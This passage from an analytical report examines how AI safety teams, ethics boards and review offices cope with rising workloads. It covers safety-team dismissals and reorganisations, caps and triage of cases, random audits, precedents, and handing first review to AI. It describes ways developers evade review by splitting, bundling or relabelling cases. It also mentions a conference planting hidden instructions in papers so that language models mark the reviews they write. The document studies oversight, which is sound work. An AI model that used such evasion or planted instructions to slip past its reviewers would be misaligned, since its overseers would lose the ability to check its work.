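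Splitting a team can also make it less efficient, even if nobody leaves. For the ten reviewers in the example office, at a utilisation of 0.80, the formula for separate reviewers gives an average wait of about 1.3 working hours if anyone can take any case. If the manager divided them into five specialist pairs, each receiving a fifth of the cases, the average wait would rise to about 11 hours, because one pair could be swamped while another had nothing to do. Specialists may work fast enough to make up for this, and OpenAI's staff may already have divided their work by subject, so the reorganisation there may have made little difference to waiting times.

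### The three dismissals at OpenAI

The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, is about trust and information, and neither side has mentioned workload. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

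Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, adds details that make a simple explanation less likely. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident. Korbak says OpenAI gave the reason for the firing only verbally, and that it concerned how Korbak had communicated with METR. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that the IT department had not completed her request to remove it.

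OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, but has not published specifics. In a joint letter on 8 October, a week after the first press report, the three denied leaking to a news site concerns about the monitoring of the company's Astra model. They also feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access.

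Outsiders can't determine who is right. A company needs to be able to dismiss someone who mishandles confidential information, and it may have good reasons not to publish the details. But a reviewer whose job is to talk to an outside auditor can't do it well without knowing which conversations could get them fired, so a clear written rule would help even if OpenAI's account is correct.

The dismissals could reduce review by far more than the hours those three people worked. The three wrote that current employees had become afraid to speak up, and Wang warned that others who raised concerns might be next. If she is right, the safety teams will receive fewer cases, as a hospital ethics service does when clinicians avoid it. A company could check for this by comparing how many concerns employees raised before and after a dismissal.

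Other safety researchers have left by choice. In February, *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that several had publicly quit OpenAI and Anthropic within a week, warning of risks.

### Google's responsibility team

Google moved the team that checks its models for risk to another part of the company rather than closing it. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that roughly 90 people were to leave Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, in early September for global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. The team assesses Google's Gemini models for dangers that include chemical, biological and nuclear threats, according to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on a Russian technology site.

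The move was part of a major restructuring of the laboratory, which Nolan (2026) described in August in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. The restructuring followed delays to the laboratory's models and several prominent departures. Some employees worried that the responsibility team would become less independent and less able to find risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also mentions fears about the team's access.

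Moving the reviewers may have replaced one conflict of interest with another. The managers of a laboratory that is behind schedule have an obvious interest in quick approval, which is a good reason to take reviewers out of it, but people who lobby governments also have an interest in favourable findings. It would be reassuring if Google disclosed who can now delay a release on the team's advice.

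Loss of access would also reduce the team's capacity. Suppose each case in the example office took an extra hour because reviewers had to ask another department for documents and test results. Utilisation would rise from 0.80 to 1 with the same reviewers and number of cases. A manager who saw only the growing queue might hire more people even though restoring access would be cheaper.

### The US government's testing centre

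The American government's AI testing centre is short of money and has also lost leaders and some independence. It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models for safety and capability. The Associated Press reported in November that it receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). If each employee cost $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, that would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

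The centre has also lost two directors. The government hired one in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the parent institute is now also acting director. In August, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular AI systems.

In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration made its AI decisions. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House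 had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally.

Critics fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Supporters of the change think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen. A larger budget would let the centre test more models, but the public would learn little unless it published the results. Money alone also wouldn't give it the power to delay a release. In September President Trump asked companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact, and his administration has not said how it will monitor them.

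### What the five questions show

The table applies the five questions to each case. A dash means the public accounts described above report nothing on that question.

| Case | Backlog or shortage | Left over workload | Advice overruled or bypassed | Membership disputed | Work moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google council, 2019 | No, it never met | – | – | Yes | – |
| Axon board, 2022 | – | – | Yes | – | Partly, to a council with a narrower remit |
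| Twitter team, 2022 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Microsoft team, 2023 | Strain after earlier cuts | – | – | – | Partly, to other offices |
| Meta team, 2023 | – | – | Little autonomy | – | Yes |
| OpenAI Superalignment, 2024 | Too little computing power | – | Priorities disputed | – | Yes |
| OpenAI AGI Readiness, 2024 | – | – | – | – | – |
| OpenAI Mission Alignment, 2026 | – | – | – | – | – |
| OpenAI safety and research merger, 2026 | – | – | – | – | Yes |
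| OpenAI Preparedness, 2026 (closure denied) | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| OpenAI dismissals, 2026 | – | – | Disputed | – | – |
| Google responsibility team, 2026 | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| US testing centre, 2026 | Small budget | – | Reports stopped | – | Partly, to the White House |

Excluding the dismissals and the government centre leaves eleven corporate closures and reorganisations. No public account gives a backlog or resignations over workload as the cause, and most describe conflict, cost-cutting or reorganisation. These cases therefore don't show that workload destroyed AI boards and safety teams, and are poor evidence that hiring more reviewers would have saved them.

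The eleven closures don't show that overload is harmless either. Even if they were a random sample and overload always became public, overload could still cause as many as 24% of closures. Neither condition holds, because five of the eleven happened at OpenAI, and reporters are much more likely to hear about a board that resigns in protest than about one that stops meeting because its members are busy.

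### Whether fast releases cause both problems

Overload and conflict may have the same cause. A company that releases more products gives its reviewers more cases and more occasions to refuse something an executive wants. If the example office refuses 2% of cases, it has one refusal to defend at 50 cases a week and two at 100. Doubling the staff would keep the queue short but wouldn't reduce the number of arguments.

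A backlog can also provoke the conflict directly, when developers complain about delayed releases and an executive decides that the reviewers are the obstacle and breaks up the team. The company would call this streamlining, and outsiders would not learn that it began with too few reviewers.

There is some evidence that pressure to release products contributed to both overload and lost authority. Platformer reported that a Microsoft executive, explaining the 2022 reorganisation, told the ethics team of strong pressure from the top to get OpenAI's latest models to customers very quickly. Leike complained that products had taken priority over safety. Google's reorganisation followed delays to its models, though the timing alone doesn't show that anyone blamed the responsibility team for the delays.

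The reply doesn't apply to all of these groups. Google's council closed before it had any cases to review, and Twitter was cutting jobs across the company. Axon's board had only two scheduled meetings a year, but nothing suggests that Axon bypassed it because its members were too busy to answer. The company could have called a special meeting before announcing the school drones.

Speed is therefore a plausible cause of some closures, particularly inside the large AI developers, but the public record can't show how many. A company's own records could show whether a backlog led to the conflict. If it did, waiting times and complaints about delay should have risen before the company began to overrule its reviewers. If executives simply disliked the answers, the company would have overruled quick refusals about as often as slow ones. In the second case, the office should slow the flow of releases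 or strengthen its authority, because extra staff would speed up its answers without making executives more willing to accept them.

### Protecting a board's authority

In April 2023, before most of these closures, Schuett and colleagues discussed several ways to make a board harder to ignore or remove. They drew on a handful of existing boards and their own reasoning. They didn't compare how boards performed with and without each protection, and they warned that no single design suits every company.

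The strongest protection is binding power. A company can sign a contract with a legally separate board, agreeing to follow the board's decisions. The contract might let the company's directors override a refusal only by the same majority the board reached. Even then, the board can't physically stop a release, and the company would at worst be liable for breach of contract. Schuett and colleagues think binding decisions would probably make boards more effective, but the only example they found was Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on posts rather than model releases.

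The power to make binding decisions might well have helped Axon's board if the contract had covered new products and required the company to consult the board before announcing them. It would not have resolved the dispute over who sat on Google's council. For that problem, Schuett and colleagues suggest having a committee with enough time and expertise choose the first members carefully.

A board with real power also needs more time. Candelon and colleagues recommend that the head of the AI committee sign off on every AI project and that the committee have a veto. They argue that a stronger and more credible board is less likely to become a bottleneck, but they offer no data for this, and two of them worked at a consultancy whose clients include some of the companies they mention. If Google's eight council members had discussed each project for half an hour, four full-day meetings would have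 covered 64 projects a year, little more than the example office receives in a week. Unlike an advisory council, which can leave most projects alone, a council that must approve every project delays all the ones it hasn't reached. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a board should add members as its workload grows.

*Separate funding* makes it harder for a company to punish a board by cutting its budget. Schuett and colleagues prefer indirect funding, such as a trust that the company pays several years in advance. This would protect the board's budget after a bad quarter or an unpopular decision, though the company could still refuse to renew the funding. Separate funding is harder to arrange for an internal team, because its members are employees and use the company's computers.

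*Fixed terms and limits on removal* protect individual members. Schuett and colleagues suggest that removing someone should require a special majority and a specific reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, and that nobody should lose a seat over a substantive decision. In the case of the OpenAI dismissals, the company cites misconduct and the researchers suspect retaliation, so a ban on retaliation would not settle the dispute unless someone independent could examine the evidence.

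Publication lets outsiders see when a company ignores advice. A board can publish its decisions, and its members can threaten to resign in public. Axon bypassed its board even though the board had published two annual reports, but the project was paused after members resigned publicly. Members can carry out that threat only once, so it suits a single grave dispute better than a series of small ones. Regular publication also helps outsiders notice when reports stop. Congress could ask why the US centre had stopped releasing reports because the centre had released them before.

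None of these protections transfers easily to an internal safety team, which management can usually disband at will. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an internal ethics board report directly to the company's directors, ideally to a risk committee. A safety team could do the same, so that executives could not disband it without the directors hearing the team's case.

The team should also record every refusal, along with who overruled it and why if it was overruled, and send copies to the directors. The numbers will be too small to give a precise rate. If the company overrules 5 of 20 refusals in a year, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. But the directors can still ask about the five products that the company released anyway.

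## Limiting and sorting the cases that reach human reviewers

An office whose refusals the company follows can still receive more cases than it can review, and the obvious response is to hire more reviewers. If the example office's load doubled to 100 cases a week at 4 hours each, it would need 20 reviewers instead of ten to keep utilisation at 0.80, or 24 posts after allowing for the 15% of capacity lost to turnover. If the load doubled again, it would need 48 posts.

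The office can instead change which cases reach a reviewer, or how long the reviewer spends on them. The benefit depends on the mix of cases. Suppose 60% of the example office's cases are light, taking 2 hours 40 minutes on average, and 40% are heavy, taking 6 hours, so the overall average is still 4 hours.

### Caps on arrivals

With a cap, the office accepts a fixed number of cases and turns away or postpones the rest. At a utilisation of 0.85, the example office could accept about 53 cases a week. Academic conferences have recently tested caps on a large scale, because AI lets people write papers much faster than experts can review them.

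The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers for each of its 2025 and 2026 conferences. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes the rules that the 99-member program committee adopted for 2027. Each author may appear on at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 papers, or perhaps many more without new rules. In early November 2026, just after the deadline, the STOC submissions page listed 1,665.

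The cap did not stop STOC's submissions from doubling, because it limits the number of papers per author but not the number of authors. 333 people submitting five papers each could have produced 1,665. The total might have been higher without the cap, but there is little evidence of that from other conferences. Submissions to two theory conferences with earlier deadlines rose by 50% and 66%, less than STOC's 108%. AI tools may have improved between the deadlines, so the comparison doesn't show that the cap failed.

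The video may do more than the cap to limit the number of papers that need review. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the conference treats a paper as withdrawn if its authors haven't uploaded a video by 16 November. Making a video of 20 to 30 minutes takes authors some effort for every paper. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they can reject a paper for a poor talk alone, which could save them from checking a long proof that its authors can't explain. An AI office could similarly ask developers for a recorded walkthrough of each heavy case.

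A cap also does little if almost no one would exceed it. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, limits each author to 20 papers for 2027, but fewer than 0.2% of authors had exceeded that number the year before. By STOC's count, ICLR still received 60,000 submissions, triple the previous year's total. AAAI, another AI conference, has a lower cap of 10 per author.

ICLR's other new limit addresses the shortage of reviewers more directly by allowing each author only one paper that has no co-author qualified to review for the conference. About 20% of the previous year's submissions had no such co-author, so they added to the reviewing work without supplying a reviewer. An AI office could adapt this rule by giving larger allowances to teams that lend it trained reviewers. A team that wanted four more cases a week would have to supply about 19 hours of review time, and its reviewers should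 work on other teams' cases. ICLR acknowledges that its rule gives qualified researchers a reason to sell or give away authorship on papers they didn't help write.

### Flow-by-Flow

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, proposes capping reviewers' hours instead of the number of cases. The institution uses its own records to work out how much work reviewers can do before their error rate starts to rise. It then sets a weekly limit below that point, and any unfinished work waits until the next week. If a case turns out to be much harder than it looked, reviewers finish fewer cases that week instead of working past the limit.

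A limit on weekly review hours protects the time spent on each case but doesn't prevent a backlog. If the example office set its limit at 250 hours and 100 cases arrived each week, reviewers would still spend 4 hours on each case, and the backlog would grow by 37.5 cases a week. To keep waits short, the office would have to admit only about 53 cases a week and openly decide what to do with the other 47. If demand then doubled every year, the office could admit 27% of cases the next year and 13% the year after. Naito's main argument for the design is that overload already rations review through delay and hurried reading, and that an open rule at least lets people see and contest the rationing.

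To decide which cases can join the queue directly, Naito uses a score based on things that software can count, such as pages or references:

S = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × …

Each x is a count divided by the median for past cases, and each w is a weight that the institution estimates from its records of review time. With all weights at 1, a case with twice the median on three counts scores 8. A case with ten times the median on one count and a fifth of the median on the other two scores 10, because counts below the median don't lower the score. An AI office might count the tools an agent can use, the databases it can reach and the pages of documentation. The score estimates how much work a case will take, so it can't replace a judgment of risk, since giving an agent access to one more database may be dangerous even if it takes only minutes to describe.

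Cases above a set score, or beyond an applicant's allowance, can still enter the queue if the applicant meets an extra requirement. Naito argues that this requirement shouldn't involve judging the cases' content or take up reviewers' time. It should also take a person with a verified identity some time for each extra case, so that nobody can use money or AI to submit thousands at once. To show that a system could meet all these conditions, Naito describes one in which applicants wait at an office for two hours or more per case. Naito doesn't recommend this in practice, since it would burden disabled and distant applicants most. It also wouldn't deter anyone with a valuable case. Naito calculates that if a submission is worth 10,000 to someone whose time is worth 30 an hour, the wait would have to exceed 300 hours to deter them.

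Naito expects slower growth in demand to help for longer than hiring does. If the number of reviewers stays fixed, the time before demand exceeds capacity is

t = ln(s) / ln(1 + g)

where s is capacity divided by current demand and g is yearly growth. The example office has s = 1.25, so at 30% growth it has about ten months. Doubling its staff would extend that to three and a half years, while halving growth to 15% would extend it only to about 19 months. An office that is already nearly full should therefore hire even if it also tries to slow demand. Limits on growth are better in the long run only if they stay effective, and they work best if they stop the growth altogether.

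Nobody has tried Flow-by-Flow as a whole, so the evidence for it comes from a simulation. It delayed overload by a median of three years compared with hiring and training alone, but Naito had to assume how well the score would work and for how long. If applicants learned to get around the score within about six years, hiring alone did at least as well in most runs. The limit on submissions was more dependable than the score, and it never did worse than hiring alone as long as it took no resources from hiring.

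Some of Naito's reasoning doesn't apply inside a company, because it concerns institutions such as patent offices, where anyone can apply. (Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before.) A company can limit how many releases its teams propose. It has less control over how many actions its AI agents propose, unless it also limits how many agents run.

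### Triage by risk

Triage saves time on cases that seem unlikely to do harm. If the example office cut its light reviews to one hour, the average case would take 3 hours instead of 4. At a utilisation of 0.85, it could then accept about 71 cases a week instead of 53. Sorting takes time too, and if it took 15 minutes per case, the office could accept only 65.

Triage can't free enough time for the office to handle twice as many cases. At 100 cases a week, the 40 heavy ones would take 240 of the 250 available hours, leaving ten minutes for each of the other 60 and no slack for a busy week. Even if the office stopped reviewing light cases entirely, it could safely accept only about 88 cases a week.

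Ethics boards have long used lighter review for low-risk studies, and Meta's experience with code suggests that a risk score can identify changes that seldom cause trouble. Such rules are harder to write for AI agents because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, agents are meant to handle tasks without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list in advance everything they might do. A rule that sends only listed dangers to full review would miss the unlisted ones. It is safer to list the actions that qualify for light review and send everything else to a person.

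The list of actions an agent can take without approval can grow as evidence accumulates. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends widening an agent's authority one step at a time within a single class of action, and not counting success in one class as evidence about another. An agent that has correctly updated a thousand test files may no longer need approval for that, but its record is not evidence that it can safely delete customer records. Jarmak also recommends that some actions always require approval.

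Letting a person approve an agent's whole plan instead of each step also reduces the number of approvals. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers already treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. Approving only the plan is risky unless software stops the agent when it departs from the plan.

Triage fails when cases are mislabeled. If 5% of the light cases in a weekly intake of 71 were really heavy, about two cases a week would get one hour of review instead of six. A rise in the share of cases labeled light, without any change in what the company builds, would be an early sign of mislabeling. Incidents traced to cases labeled light are stronger evidence, but they are available only after the harm has occurred.

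### Random audit

In a random audit, reviewers fully examine a random sample of cases and give the rest light review or none. They can find bad labels this way before an incident reveals them. At its normal 50 cases a week, the example office would have 30 light ones. Giving a random ten of these the full 2 hours 40 minutes would add about 17 hours of work a week, but utilisation would still be only 0.67 because the other light reviews had become shorter. If reviewers found no serious faults in the 130 cases they audited in a quarter, the true rate among light cases would probably be below 2.3%.

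Audits also discourage developers from mislabelling cases, because developers can't predict which cases reviewers will check. Suppose calling a heavy case light saves a developer ten days. If reviewers audit one light case in ten and always spot a false label, the penalty must be a delay of more than 90 days for mislabelling to lose the developer time on average. If they audit one in three, a delay of just over 20 days is enough. An office that can't impose long delays therefore needs to audit a large share of light cases.

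There is little direct evidence on random audits of AI deployments, but the statistics are well understood. A random sample is poor at measuring how well a check catches rare faults. In an example from Jarmak, 20 of 1,000 items are defective. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defective items, so if the check missed one, the measured detection rate would fall by 50 percentage points. Auditors can find more faults by oversampling the types of case they suspect, but they then need to adjust for this when they estimate the overall rate.

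An audit won't catch mistakes in the cases it leaves out, so irreversible steps such as publishing a model's weights still need review beforehand. Audits also fail if nobody acts on the results. Managers should be concerned if reviewers keep postponing audits in busy weeks, or repeatedly find serious faults in a type of case that still qualifies for light review.

### Precedents

Some bodies decide a small number of cases thoroughly and expect others to apply the reasoning. Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads after people have exhausted Meta's own process. The Board selects which cases to hear, and its decision on a post binds Meta unless carrying it out could break the law (Oversight Board, 2024). It also recommends changes to the rules that apply to other users.

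The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 558,235 appeals in 2024, a third more than in 2023, and 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 appeals. Only 32 of the decisions were standard decisions, which involve an in-depth review, and two were expedited. The other 31 were summary decisions. According to the board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, these cover posts on which Meta reversed its decision after the board selected the case.

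The board therefore does very little for the typical person who appeals, but its recommendations can reach far more people than its decisions. On the board's recommendation, Meta began letting users avoid a penalty for a first, less serious violation by completing a short educational exercise. Over three months in early 2025, nearly 3 million people started the exercise, and more than 80% finished it.

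The Oversight Board's recommendations to Meta aren't binding, as Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* notes. By August 2025 the board had made 317. It counts 74% of them as implemented, in progress or describing work that Meta says it already does. But published information showed full implementation of 60, about a fifth, and partial implementation of another 47. Meta had declined 46 and omitted or reframed 26. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) states that the company had responded to 326 recommendations by December 2025, but a response may be a refusal.

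A body that promises everyone an individual review needs far more staff. Appeals Centre Europe, which reviews disputes between users and social media platforms under EU law, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026 (*Transparency Report*, 2026). In the year to September it received 43,000 and more than doubled its case review team to handle them (*Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media*, 2026). Its decisions aren't binding on platforms, so individual review doesn't guarantee users a remedy.

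Precedents could help an AI office more than triage does, because they can save time on heavy cases. Suppose 100 cases arrive each week, 60 light ones that take an hour each and 40 heavy ones that take six. If half of the heavy cases closely match an earlier decision, and a reviewer can confirm each match in an hour, the week's cases take 200 hours instead of 300. Even with another ten hours a week spent writing up new precedents, the example office's ten reviewers would have a utilisation of 0.84, so they could just about cope with the doubling.

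It is uncertain whether half of heavy AI cases would match a precedent. Two hospitals might use the same model on very different patients, and a decision about last year's model may not hold after an update. Each precedent should therefore list the facts it depends on, such as the model's version and the tools the model can use, and expire when those facts change. If reviewers start to accept looser matches, the office will seem to be coping while most of its heavy cases go without proper review. The office can check for this by fully reviewing a random sample of the claimed matches.

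### Splitting, bundling and relabelling

Applicants change what they submit in response to an office's rules. A cap on the number of cases encourages them to bundle several changes into one case. If the example office accepted 53 cases a week and bundling raised the average from 4 hours to 5, the work would take 265 hours and the backlog would grow, even with the cap met. Naito cites a similar response at the European Patent Office, which in 2008 began charging for extra claims, each of which defines part of what a patent protects. Applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection.

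Lighter review for small cases encourages developers to split large cases into small ones. Suppose the example office receives its usual 50 cases, 20 of them heavy, and developers split ten of the heavy ones into three light cases each. The office would then count 70 cases, while its hours of work would fall from 150 to 120. It would appear to be reviewing more cases with less effort, but nobody would have examined those ten changes as a whole. The share of heavy cases would have dropped from 40% to 14%, which the office should question.

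A developer can relabel a system without changing the work, by describing a new model as an update, or a tool that makes decisions as one that only gives advice. If the categories are vague, the developer may do this honestly. The office can reduce relabelling by basing categories on facts that software can verify, such as which databases a system can write to, and by having someone other than the applicant assign the label.

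The office can catch splitting by adding up all changes to a system over a month and requiring full review once the total passes a threshold. It can address bundling by counting hours instead of cases. Combining several measures, as Naito's score does, makes evasion harder, but random audits are harder still to evade because AI can quickly rewrite a proposal to fit almost any published limit.

### What to do with the excess

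The table shows how many posts the example office would need under different designs at 100 cases a week, assuming a utilisation of 0.80 and a 15% loss to turnover.

| What reviewers do | Hours a week | Utilisation with ten reviewers | Posts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every case in full | 400 | 1.60 | 24 |
| Review heavy cases in full and spend an hour on each light one | 300 | 1.20 | 18 |
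| Review heavy cases and a random fifth of light ones in full | 272 | 1.09 | 16 |
| Spend an hour on each light case, and settle half of heavy ones by precedent | 210 | 0.84 | 13 |

Until the office fills those posts, its reviewers won't have time for some cases. The office can make those cases wait, refuse them by default, or let them go ahead unreviewed.

Making cases wait is fair and easy to explain, but it can't solve a lasting shortage. With one-hour light reviews and 100 cases a week, the example office would fall 50 hours further behind every week. After about four months, a new case would wait three and a half weeks. Waiting works well for a temporary surge, especially if the office knows when it will end.

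Denying requests by default stops the queue from growing. CVPR, a computer vision conference, rejects any papers beyond an author's limit of 25 without reviewing them. This is simple to administer, but something valuable may be refused without anyone looking at it. Naito suggests quotas or lotteries when other limits would be too harsh, which at least stops the most persistent applicants from taking every place. When an AI agent requests an action that can't be undone, refusal is the safer default.

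Releasing cases unreviewed places no burden on the developer and may be reasonable for light cases if reviewers audit some of them, but it is hard to defend for heavy ones. It can also happen by accident. Jarmak warns that a review can record a rejection while the software still allows the change to run, so a case that is formally "waiting" may already be in use. The office should check that the software cannot release a case without its approval.

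Whether a release should wait for review depends on the value of the review and the cost of the delay. Suppose a heavy release has a 2% chance of a fault that would cost $500,000, and review catches 70% of such faults. Review is worth $7,000 on average, so if each week's delay costs $2,000, the release should wait up to three and a half weeks for it. For a light release with a 0.1% chance of the same fault, review is worth only $350, less than the cost of one working day's delay.

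These calculations don't account for who bears the losses. The developer bears most of the losses from delay, while users or strangers may bear most of the harm from a fault, so a developer left to choose will release too early. The calculations also don't work for disasters that nobody can price or reverse. The office should hold any case that risks such a disaster, however long the queue is.

### Slowing deployment to match review

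If reviewers can't keep up even after triage and hiring, the company can release less. With one-hour light reviews, the example office could safely accept about 71 of 100 weekly cases, so the company would have to hold back the other 29.

The case for this is that more deployment can mean more harm even if each system becomes safer. In an example from Naito, AI triples the number of applications an agency receives and better screening halves its chance of error on each one, but the agency still approves 50% more harmful products. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities by more than 100 contributors, warns that AI capabilities and deployment are growing faster than people's ability to measure and manage the risks. It doesn't argue that every company should slow down.

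The main argument against slowing is that the benefits may also have tripled. If each useful release helps as many people as before, the added benefit could outweigh a 50% rise in harm. This depends largely on how bad the worst outcomes are. Three times as many helpful scheduling tools can easily make up for some extra scheduling errors, but no number of them would make up for an agent that shuts down a hospital's records. Naito applies the argument for slowing only where errors can do severe or irreversible harm.

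A company that slows down alone may also lose customers to one that doesn't, and some of the harm would then happen anyway. Naito raises a similar problem for patent offices and regulators, since applicants can move to another country. But review can help sales. Bengio and colleagues observe that doubts about safety are holding back adoption, so buyers may prefer a product that someone has properly checked.

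Slowing all releases equally would be wasteful, since most of the risk probably comes from a minority of them. A company could give each team a fixed number of review hours per month and let the team choose which releases to use them on. A heavy release would use six times as many hours as a light one, so teams would have a reason to drop marginal projects before asking for review. Because they would also be tempted to make heavy projects look light, the office should still assign the labels.

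Security fixes need a separate review process, because delaying them leaves people exposed to a known danger. The office could let an urgent fix go out at once and review it within a day or two. Teams would be tempted to call other releases urgent, so any release sent out this way that turns out not to be a security fix should count double against the team's budget.

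## Handing the first review to AI

An office that can neither hire enough reviewers nor slow releases may let AI do the first review. The time saved and the scrutiny lost depend on which of three jobs the office gives the AI.

### Three jobs for AI

In *preparation*, AI gathers the documents, checks them for gaps and drafts a list of concerns, and a person decides the case. To be able to disagree with the draft, that person needs access to the original documents, time to read the important ones, and enough expertise to notice what the draft leaves out.

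In *delegation*, AI decides the low-risk cases and people audit a sample. Auditors must be able to review these cases without help, overturn the AI's decisions, and stop the AI from deciding a whole type of case if they find a problem in the sample.

In *replacement*, AI decides every case, and people usually see a case only after an appeal or an incident. They must still be able to switch the AI off, which is practical only if they can then do the work themselves or hold releases until someone fixes the fault.

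Suppose the example office receives 100 cases a week. AI decides the 60 light ones, and reviewers audit one in ten of those, spending the full 2 hours 40 minutes on each. The audits take 16 hours, but the 40 heavy cases still take 240, so the office needs 256 hours and has 250.

| What AI does | Hours of human work a week | Utilisation with ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 | 1.60 |
| Prepares heavy cases, cutting them from 6 hours to 4 | 320 | 1.28 |
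| Decides light cases, with one in ten audited | 256 | 1.02 |
| Prepares heavy cases and decides light ones | 176 | 0.70 |
| Decides every case, with one in ten audited | 40 | 0.16 |

The 176-hour figure depends on reviewers finding as much in 4 hours with a prepared file as they did in 6 without one. If one in five heavy cases came back later and needed ten more hours, the rework would use up all the time that preparation had saved.

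Two reviewers could do the 40 hours of audits in the last row, which might tempt a manager to keep only two. If the office did that and then had to switch the AI off, those two reviewers could finish about 12 of the 100 cases arriving each week.

### Whether preparation preserves scrutiny

The best experiment on AI as an assistant took place at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which received 24,661 papers for 2026. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,008 reviewers to a rule that banned language models. Another 912 could use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge the work. The researchers compared reviews of 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group.

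The choice of rule made almost no difference. Average scores differed by 0.002 on a six-point scale, and reviewers in the two groups were about equally confident. Reviews were slightly longer where the rule allowed AI, but the senior researchers overseeing the process rated both groups' reviews about the same. In a separate comparison that randomised papers instead of reviewers, the conference accepted 27.0% of papers under the ban and 26.5% under the looser rule.

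This is reassuring about limited assistance, but many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted using a language model. Under the looser rule, 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use, such as asking for a paper's strengths and weaknesses. The experiment therefore estimates the effect of changing the rule more than the effect of using AI. It also measured scores and ratings, so it can't show whether either group missed more faults.

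An office that restricts AI to preparation should expect some reviewers to let it make judgments too, especially in busy weeks. Some ICML reviewers said an overwhelming load made them "rely more heavily on LLM assistance than intended". Such restrictions are also difficult to enforce. The conference hid instructions in papers so that a language model would add telltale phrases to a review, but this flagged only about 1.5% of the reviews covered by its ban on AI use.

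The time saved is also uncertain. About 76% of the reviewers who used AI said it had saved them time, but nobody timed them, and people can be badly wrong about this. Qi and Wang cite a 2025 experiment by METR in which experienced software developers believed AI had made them faster, when they had taken 19% longer. AI tools have improved since, but the example office should still time its reviewers before it counts on 4 hours per heavy case.

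An AI that helps prepare a review can also end up doing the review without anyone deciding that it should. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, studied 1.02 million code changes in 207 open-source projects as the projects moved from human review to review with language models, and then with AI agents. When an agent began the review or several agents took part, the agents usually inspected the code and posted a summary, and a human then added one short comment. One person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the change.

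Decisions got faster in most projects. In projects that adopted AI gradually, the time to a decision fell from 8.5 to 6.0 days per thousand lines of code. In those that used little AI at first and then adopted agents rapidly, it fell from 10.4 to 5.9. Projects that had relied heavily on earlier language models saw no significant change.

Part of the improvement may come from how Zhong and colleagues measured speed. They divided review time by the size of the change, which makes big changes look quick. A 2,000-line change that takes four days works out to 2 days per 1,000 lines, while a 100-line change that takes one day works out to 10. In both groups of projects that sped up, reviews involving agents tended to cover larger changes.

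Faster decisions didn't bring better reviews by the measures Zhong and colleagues used. They counted warning signs such as very large changes, missing context and decisions that took more than two days. Between 69% and 76% of human-only reviews had at least one such sign, compared with 78% to 94% of reviews involving AI. Most of the gap came from one sign, the same reviewer handling at least half of an author's changes. An AI account that reviews everything will show that sign automatically, so the gap is weak evidence of worse reviewing. The study didn't count the faults that got through, so any harm from the quicker decisions is as unclear as at the software company where automated review overtook human review.

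Research on AI for ethics boards is at an earlier stage. Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, tested whether GPT-4 and GPT-4o could reliably extract a study's aims, design, risks and benefits from Japanese protocols and consent forms. *Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse* covers a narrower task, in which GPT-4.1 checked what consent forms allow researchers to do with the data later. Its average accuracy was at best about 82%, so even then about two in ten answers were wrong. Newer models should do better, but extracting facts from a protocol is much easier than judging whether the study is ethical.

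### How well AI judges a case

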